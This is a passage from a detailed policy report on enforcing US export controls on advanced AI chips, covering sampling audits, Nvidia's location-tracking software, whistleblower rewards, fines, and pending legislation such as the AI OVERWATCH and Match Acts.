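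An inspector can check chips that are offline, and doesn't have to check all of them. If 1% of a very large stock is missing, each chip picked at random has a 99% chance of being there. The chance that *n* chips are all there is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. An inspector who asks to see 299 random chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

| Chips that should be there | Missing chips (1%) | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one missing |
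|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 299 |

Once a stock of chips is large, its size hardly affects how many chips inspectors need to sample. A sample of 299 from all the chips exported to Southeast Asia would probably reveal a 1% diversion, but it wouldn't rule out diversion by any particular company. To test for a 1% diversion at each of 20 sites with 10,000 chips apiece, inspectors would have to check about 5,900 chips in total. Smaller diversions require larger samples, about 3,000 chips if only one in a thousand is missing.

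Large thefts are much easier to catch. If half the chips are gone, five random checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one missing. In the Super Micro case, auditors counted far more servers than they needed to, but the servers were allegedly dummies. Switching on a handful and authenticating their chips would have been more useful than reading thousands of labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and confirming who the company's representatives are.

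A chip may be missing because it failed and was replaced, rather than because it was smuggled. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, one or two chips in a sample of 299 would be replaced each year, so a data centre that had smuggled nothing could easily fail an inspection if its inventory was out of date.

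Audits also work better when owners can't predict them, because an owner who knows the date can borrow chips for the day or prepare fakes. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that, instead of visiting, BIS could choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner could still fly a chip in from Shenzhen within 48 hours, so they recommend requiring an established courier, whose records would show where the parcel was sent from. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake, so some of the work would shift to them.

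### Seals and cameras

A tamper-evident seal is a numbered tag that breaks or visibly changes when someone opens the box or server it closes. A manufacturer could photograph the seal before shipment so that an inspector could compare it later. Seals are most useful in transit and in warehouses, where chips can't respond to signals. They would also make it harder to move a label from a real server to a dummy. However, a seal doesn't reveal where a server is, and a smuggler can send a server to China with its seal intact. Data centres also have to break seals to make repairs.

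The International Atomic Energy Agency combines seals with cameras, some in tamper-evident housings, to watch nuclear material without keeping staff on site. BIS could do the same in data centres, or ask employees to carry a camera around while an inspector gives instructions. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate it live. An inspector can make faking harder by asking employees to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack.

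Avellar and Grunewald also warn against relying too much on declared sites, because inspections of such sites failed to uncover Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the 1990s. Chip inspectors have one advantage, because a few companies design nearly all advanced chips and their sales records could show how many there are to find.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has gone furthest in putting these ideas into practice. In late 2025 it privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, a report based on Reuters. Nvidia planned for the software to support its Blackwell chips first. Researchers had already built a simpler prototype for the older H100.

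The resulting product, Fleet Intelligence, is mainly a management tool. Customers install a program that reports each chip's temperature, power use and location to a dashboard but can't switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the software unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

Nvidia has since made it harder to decline. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region must enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, so that BIS could audit their chips. It will also check customers' sites after delivery, as CBS News reports in *Nvidia expands chip export controls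 and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

The software covers more than 100,000 chips, which makes it a serious trial, but Megaspeed alone may have bought about as many. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software and has not disclosed what will happen to companies that refuse. The obvious penalty is to stop supplying them, which would not deter a shell company making a single purchase.

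Huang has said that Nvidia studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips, but BIS still considered Megaspeed a diversion risk. Letting BIS audit the data directly would make such assurances easier to believe.

### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could of course meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

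Trade associations also want tests on a global scale before the law takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test the system globally without deploying it. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*), but it controls the data centres where they run. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, because it runs on customers' premises. It makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although success with willing customers doesn't show how well the software would work against a determined smuggler.

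### Security and buyers' trust

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory tracking could give hackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, has made a related argument against secret backdoors, and Chinese regulators have questioned the company about them.

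Some security specialists respond that engineers can build location checks without exposing customers' data. Timing a chip's signed reply reveals roughly where the chip is but not what it is calculating. Huizenga's text also would not direct Commerce to require kill switches, hardware changes or anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's security. Commerce could accept site audits instead for computers kept off the internet. The register may be the greater risk, because foreign spies would value a list of who has every advanced chip and where.

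Even a secure system could deter buyers. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as free of tracking. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the bill to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He voted for that law, but says foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

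Huawei's sales are weak evidence that tracking would drive customers away, because they were made in China, where the US and Chinese governments had both restricted purchases of Nvidia's chips. The satellite precedent is more relevant, but location checks are a much lighter burden than missile rules. Buyers are more likely to accept the checks while Nvidia's chips are better than the alternatives and hard to get. The objection would become stronger if Chinese chips caught up.

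### What agents would still have to do

Automatic checks could cover 100,000 chips in far less time than an officer needs to visit one data centre. They would be most useful for ruling out honest buyers, so that BIS could send its few overseas officers to the rest.

Suppose that BIS tracks 100,000 chips and smugglers divert 1,000 of them in a year. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, another 450 would go silent because of faults, so about 69% of the silent chips would be smuggled. If smugglers diverted only 100, the share would be 18%, and most alerts would be false. Data centres could explain many of the false alerts by reporting repairs. BIS could also look for clusters, because a single silent chip is probably broken, but several hundred at one address would be a good reason to visit.

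Alerts could also prompt agents to investigate much earlier. In the Super Micro case, the alleged shipments in spring 2025 ended in mid-May, months before the Commerce Department's inspection. If the buyer had been required to connect the chips within 30 days of delivery, a missed deadline would have given BIS a lead by about mid-June. That would have been too late to stop those shipments, but perhaps early enough to stop later ones.

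A missing signal can't show who repacked a server, who paid for it or whether the seller knew, so someone would still have to gather the evidence prosecutors need. Avellar and Grunewald propose using signals as a first check, then video, then visits to the most suspicious sites. Private auditors could do some of this work, but the United States has no system for accrediting them. BIS could also refuse new licences to a buyer that couldn't account for its chips, which would take far less staff time than a prosecution.

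Like visits, location checks would not detect a Chinese developer renting chips in Malaysia. They also would not let anyone disable a chip that turned up in China. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The law would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify that licence before connecting.

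## Proposals to change the agency and its powers

A location signal can show that a chip has gone missing, but investigators need a witness or a document to find out who took it. Two sets of proposals would give BIS more of that evidence, one by paying informants and the other by improving its data. Other proposals would raise the maximum fines, merge BIS with other agencies, or write into law decisions that the President and the Commerce Secretary now make.

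### Paying informants

U.S. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* in April 2025, and the Senate passed it on 20 May 2026. Under the bill, someone whose original information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, to open a formal investigation. Informants could report anonymously at first and would not have to be American.

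The Treasury already pays for tips about money laundering and sanctions violations, and BIS has encouraged informants to use that scheme. But IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the Senate bill explains that the scheme pays only when the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action. An employee who had reported Applied Materials would probably have received nothing, because only BIS fined the company. Under the bill, the same employee could have received between $25 million and $76 million.

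Informants could also help BIS prove what a company knew by pointing investigators to the relevant messages. BIS can impose most civil penalties without evidence of knowledge, but Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, reports that the agency is reluctant to do so.

The chance that someone reports an illegal shipment rises with the number of people who know about it. If ten employees know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 40%. If only three know, it is 14%. Rewards for reporting should therefore deter a large manufacturer more than a small smuggling ring.

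The scheme also gives people less reason to report small smuggling rings, because the reward is a share of the fine that BIS actually collects. A shell company with $100,000 in the bank would yield at most $30,000 for the informant. IAPS acknowledges this but replies that many server makers and distributors are large firms with assets in the United States. Singapore's police made their arrests in the $390 million server case after an anonymous tip, so some people will report smugglers without expecting a reward.

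The bill is modeled on a reward scheme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. IAPS says the SEC's scheme has helped generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade and drawn reports from more than 130 countries. Some research links it to less accounting fraud and insider trading, though IAPS describes its effect on violations as understudied. The SEC mostly deals with companies that can pay penalties, so its results are a better guide to what rewards would do at Applied Materials than at a company like Hao Global.

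Businesses worried that rewarding informants would encourage false claims, raise compliance costs and lead employees to bypass their managers. Three-quarters of the SEC's informants in fiscal 2021 had tried internal channels first. The Senate bill requires anyone claiming a reward to give information under penalty of perjury, and it lets Commerce ban people who repeatedly file reports that aren't credible.

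It also generally denies rewards to compliance and audit staff, who may be the first to notice a violation. They can still claim one if 120 days have passed since they raised the matter internally, or if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation or that reporting is necessary to prevent serious financial harm. The $510 million in Super Micro servers allegedly left for China within a few weeks, so an employee who waited 120 days to report them would have been too late to stop the shipments.

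BIS says it already has more leads than it can handle, but IAPS expects tips from insiders to be better than the average lead because they come with context and evidence. The bill would also put the fines that result from tips into a fund. BIS could use the fund to investigate tips and, once it had paid the outstanding rewards, to do other enforcement work. IAPS opposes spending the fund on other enforcement because this would give BIS a reason to pursue unjust penalties. BIS would also find it hard to spend the money on permanent staff, since most of what was left at the end of each fiscal year would go back to the Treasury.

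The bill does less to address a lack of political will to enforce the controls. The Commerce Secretary would decide which reports were credible, and an informant would get nothing if the department dropped the case or settled it without a fine. Potential informants would therefore have to believe that the department will enforce the controls before they risk reporting a violation.

In July 2025, Senate appropriators urged BIS to set up a whistleblower reward programme and asked for a report on how it would work, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase*. A House committee approved a companion bill in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's bill tracker, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The proposal is not among the three chip bills that leaders agreed in December to attach to the defence package, so it probably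 needs its own House vote before this Congress ends in early January.

### Raising the maximum fines

Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, introduced the ECRA Penalty Increase Act in November 2025. The bill would raise the fixed maximum penalty from $300,000 to $1.2 million per violation, and the alternative maximum from twice the value of the transaction to four times, according to *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025), a statement from his office. BIS's head of enforcement considers the current maximums too low, and offered to work with Congress on the right level in February testimony published by the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026), but did not propose a figure.

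Doubling the maximum fine would halve the chance of punishment needed to deter most offenders from the $1 million server sale used earlier to illustrate Becker's rule.

| Offender | Gain | Chance needed now | Chance needed under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, fined at once | $400,000 | Above 20% | Above 10% |
| Smuggler, fined at once | $1 million | Above 50% | Above 25% |
| Smuggler, fined after five years | $1 million | Above 81% | Above 40% |
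| Shell company with $100,000 | $400,000 | Even certainty is too little | Even certainty is too little |

These figures assume that BIS imposes the maximum, which it rarely does. Seagate paid about 14% of its maximum, and the ceiling would have made no difference to Exyte or Bosch. It did limit the fine on Applied Materials, which could have been about $504 million under Self's bill. The higher fixed amount would matter most for software and technical know-how, because a transfer can do great harm even if the customer pays little or nothing for it.

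Higher fines would also strengthen the incentive to self-report. Suppose a company discovers a $10 million violation that isn't egregious. If it discloses the violation, BIS's guidelines cap the starting penalty at half the transaction value, or $5 million. If it stays silent and BIS later imposes the maximum, the company pays $20 million. Disclosure is therefore cheaper on average when the chance of being caught is above 25%. A maximum of $40 million would lower that threshold to 12.5%.

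For an egregious violation, however, the guidelines set the starting penalty at up to half the legal maximum even after a disclosure. Doubling the maximum would double the penalty both for companies that disclose and for those that are caught, so the threshold for disclosing would stay at 50%. A company unsure how BIS would classify its violation might become more afraid to report it. Congress or BIS could avoid this by tying the penalty for every disclosed violation to the transaction value.

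BIS could strengthen deterrence without a new law by publishing more about what offenders did. When Axelrod ran enforcement, he criticised settlements in which companies neither admitted nor denied the charges. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, he argued that other companies could not learn from the mistakes without a statement of facts, and that a large discount sent too weak a message. Publishing the facts would be particularly useful for companies that misread the rules, as Seagate and Bosch did.

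CSIS's 2026 commentary described legislation to raise fines as still pending. Neither that legislation nor the reward scheme is among the three chip bills that leaders agreed to add to the defence package.

### Better data

BIS can already see the export declarations that companies file before shipment, but it has much less information about what happens to the goods afterward. Analysts learn little from a server's arrival in Malaysia, for example, unless they can also check whether it left. Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, has said that the bureau would benefit from knowing more about controlled goods leaving third countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025).

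Maxwell Roberts argued for a different kind of agency in "BIS should build a lean, mean, data-driven enforcement machine", an essay in the online publication *The Substrate* in February 2026. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the essay, describe data-driven checks in detail. Software would compare a licence application with the invoice, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's record of what arrived. It would also search company filings for hidden links between a buyer and a party on the Entity List. A language model could read most of these documents, leaving BIS staff to investigate the discrepancies.

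Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as having low effectiveness on their own, because smugglers can forge the papers. Ownership searches do better, but they happen before a sale and can't show what the buyer does afterwards.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose smugglers divert 1,000 of a million shipments, and software flags 90% of the diverted shipments and 1% of the innocent ones. It would produce 10,890 alerts, only 900 of them correct. If a separate ownership check then kept 80% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 1,220 would remain, and 59% of those would be correct. BIS could visit all of these, since it already makes 1,840 end-use checks a year. Combining two mediocre sources can therefore be far more useful than either alone, provided their errors are largely independent.

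BIS is far from this, and its analysts still do most of their targeting by hand. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* called for new tools after the October 2022 chip controls. In May 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, pressed Kessler to adopt commercial data and software in *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026).

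The cost of better software is hard to estimate, but Dorsey (2025), in *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, notes that the 2025 budget proposed only $122,000 more to replace BIS's outdated systems. Hiring costs give a rough idea of what better software might be worth. BIS had about 40 enforcement analysts in 2024, and its 2027 request includes about $485,000 for each new agent or support specialist. If an analyst costs about as much, software that doubled the analysts' output would replace about $19 million in new hiring each year, though BIS would still need people to follow up the alerts.

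The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, mentions a proposal from the House Foreign Affairs Committee to let BIS charge a modest fee for some licence applications. A $1,000 fee on all 30,500 applications in 2025 would have raised $30.5 million, or 13% of BIS's 2026 budget. The income would rise with the number of applications, but only companies that obeyed the law would pay the fee. It would also add to the cost of a process that many exporters already find too slow.

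### Merging the agencies

In April 2010 Robert Gates, then Defense Secretary, proposed replacing the separate licensing offices for military and dual-use goods with a single agency. He also wanted one control list, one computer system and one agency to coordinate enforcement. The Obama administration set up a coordination centre and moved many less sensitive military items to BIS's list, but Congress never created the single licensing agency.

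The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, revived the idea in its 2025 annual report. It recommended a single body for economic statecraft that would include BIS, the Treasury's sanctions office OFAC and related offices at State and Defense. Such a body could compare bank payments with shipping records and decide whether a smuggler should face a fine, a listing or frozen assets. Companies would also have one office to ask about rules that now overlap.

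In the Megaspeed case, the Treasury blamed Commerce for the delay, but the existing committee could have outvoted Commerce. The case therefore supports a merger less than it seems to, because the single head of a merged agency could block a listing alone. Whether a merged agency would be faster or slower than the present system would depend on how determined its head was to act.

A merger would also distract staff during the transition, at a time when BIS has lost about a fifth of its workforce. Many employees would keep doing separate jobs, because OFAC's work on bank accounts is very different from judging a chip's performance. Shared databases and joint teams, such as the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, could bring some of the benefits with less disruption. In December 2026, BIS was still part of Commerce and OFAC part of the Treasury.

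### Congress and the chip licences

Congress's first recent attempt to restrict chip sales by law failed. The Gain AI Act, by Senators Banks and Elizabeth Warren, would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. It would also have required sellers to certify that they had no backlog of American orders (Mondaq) and barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025).

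The Senate passed the proposal to prioritize American customers for AI chips in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). Nvidia had led the lobbying against it, with White House support. Banks says the company spent $5 million, and Eastland reports that Huang called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. Microsoft, which buys large numbers of chips, supported it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*. The administration later adopted a weaker version in its January 2026 rule on the H200.

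Banks's next bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), goes further. Introduced in April, it sorts data-centre chips mainly by the performance score that BIS uses. Its limits apply to sales to companies in China or with a Chinese parent.

| Chip | Score | Commerce's duty |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | Certify the sale and notify Congress at least 30 days before approving it |
| B200 | 36,000 | Refuse |
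| Any chip first sold after 1 January 2026 | 4,800 or more | Refuse |

The proposal in the last row would stop Nvidia from designing another chip for China just below the main limit. Before approving an H200 sale, Commerce would have to certify that the government had no information that the buyer supported China's military, even indirectly. It could hardly certify this for Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to the Chinese military. The April bill would also cancel existing licences, so companies would lose sales that BIS had already approved.

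The House version gives Congress a more direct role. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, lawmakers would have 30 days to review a licence and could block it through a joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this to the procedure used for arms sales since 1976. But the President can veto such a resolution, as Trump did in 2019 with three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. A 30-day delay would still give critics time to object publicly, which they could not do when BIS approved 879,868 chips without announcing the buyers.

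By July 2026 the Senate's version had become milder. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a statement from the senator's office, describes an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips and certification for weaker ones, but no power for Congress to block a licence. The version leaders approved in December also includes measures against Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.

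A ban would be easy for BIS to administer, because refusing a licence takes far less work than deciding which buyers to trust. Certification would add work for engineers and intelligence analysts, and BIS is short of both. Neither would help much against smugglers, because they don't apply for licences.

The industry mainly argues that refusing to sell American chips helps Huawei. Lutnick and Sacks made a similar argument for H200 sales. The April bill would require the government to study the question, including whether China would make fewer of its own chips if it could buy American ones. Nvidia has less to lose from a ban than it did a year ago, since it has stopped H200 sales to China and told investors to expect no revenue from there. In Bapat and Kwon's model, that makes the ban easier to enforce.

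### Pressing allies over chipmaking tools

Members of both parties introduced the Match Act in April 2026. The bill would ban sales to China of deep ultraviolet lithography systems, chipmaking machines that use light to print circuits on silicon, and would name five Chinese chip companies in the law itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Removing a company from the law would require another act of Congress, so Commerce couldn't drop it in a trade deal.

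Dutch and Japanese toolmakers don't face all of the strict controls that their American competitors do. FDD Action says this has let Chinese companies import hundreds of older lithography machines and use them to make advanced chips by printing a pattern in several steps. The Match Act would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, BIS would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies' tools. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that companies that broke the rule could in theory face fines, seizures or a cut-off from American technology.

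A threat to cut off ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, is hard to believe because American chipmakers depend on its products. A large fine is more plausible. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so it has a strong reason to ask the Dutch government to resist.

Eastland reports that the bill would originally have stopped ASML and others from servicing restricted machines already in China, but chipmaking companies have won a concession that allows servicing with American permission. Those machines need regular maintenance, so the law's effect will depend heavily on how many service licences BIS grants. The change returns to Commerce some of the discretion that the bill's supporters wanted to remove, and adds to its licensing staff's workload.

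The bill also includes a national security waiver for cases where talks need more time, according to Representative Goodlander's office (*Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). Suppose that matching the controls would cost an ally $3 billion in lost sales, and that controls imposed by the United States would cost it $4 billion, because it would also lose control over its own companies' licences. The ally should match the controls only if it thinks the chance of American action is above 75%, so it should wait if it expects Washington to use the waiver half the time.

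### Tying the President's hands

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up the freedom to make concessions. China can ask Trump for Blackwell chips because he could allow their sale. If Congress bans the sales, China has less to gain by asking, and officials such as Rubio no longer need to win an argument inside the White House before each summit.

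The same commitment makes it harder to promise relief. In the earlier example, sanctions would cost the target $10 billion and complying would cost it $4 billion. If a law guaranteed sanctions whatever the target did, complying would save it nothing, so it would refuse. If the law guaranteed sanctions after a refusal but ruled them out after compliance, complying would save it $10 billion. The Match Act follows the second design in its treatment of allies, except for the waiver. The AI Overwatch Act's ban is closer to the first, because China can do nothing to end it early.

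That is a reasonable choice if the aim is to keep the chips out of China rather than to win a concession, but it leaves the president less to bargain with. If Congress had written the Affiliates Rule into law, Trump could not have suspended it at Busan in exchange for rare earths. Listed companies would have had more trouble buying through their subsidiaries, but American manufacturers might have run short of magnets. Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip bills in the defence package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and it could use its mineral controls to retaliate.

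Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defence package because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). On 3 December Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. Tim Scott's approval that day probably raised that chance, though the Gain AI Act's defeat shows that a measure can still be dropped before the final text.

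Even if the ban on Blackwell-class chips becomes law, it may expire before Trump's term ends. If he signed the package on 31 December 2026 and the ban lasted 18 months, it would expire at the end of June 2028, almost seven months before he leaves office. China could wait until then and ask for the chips again.
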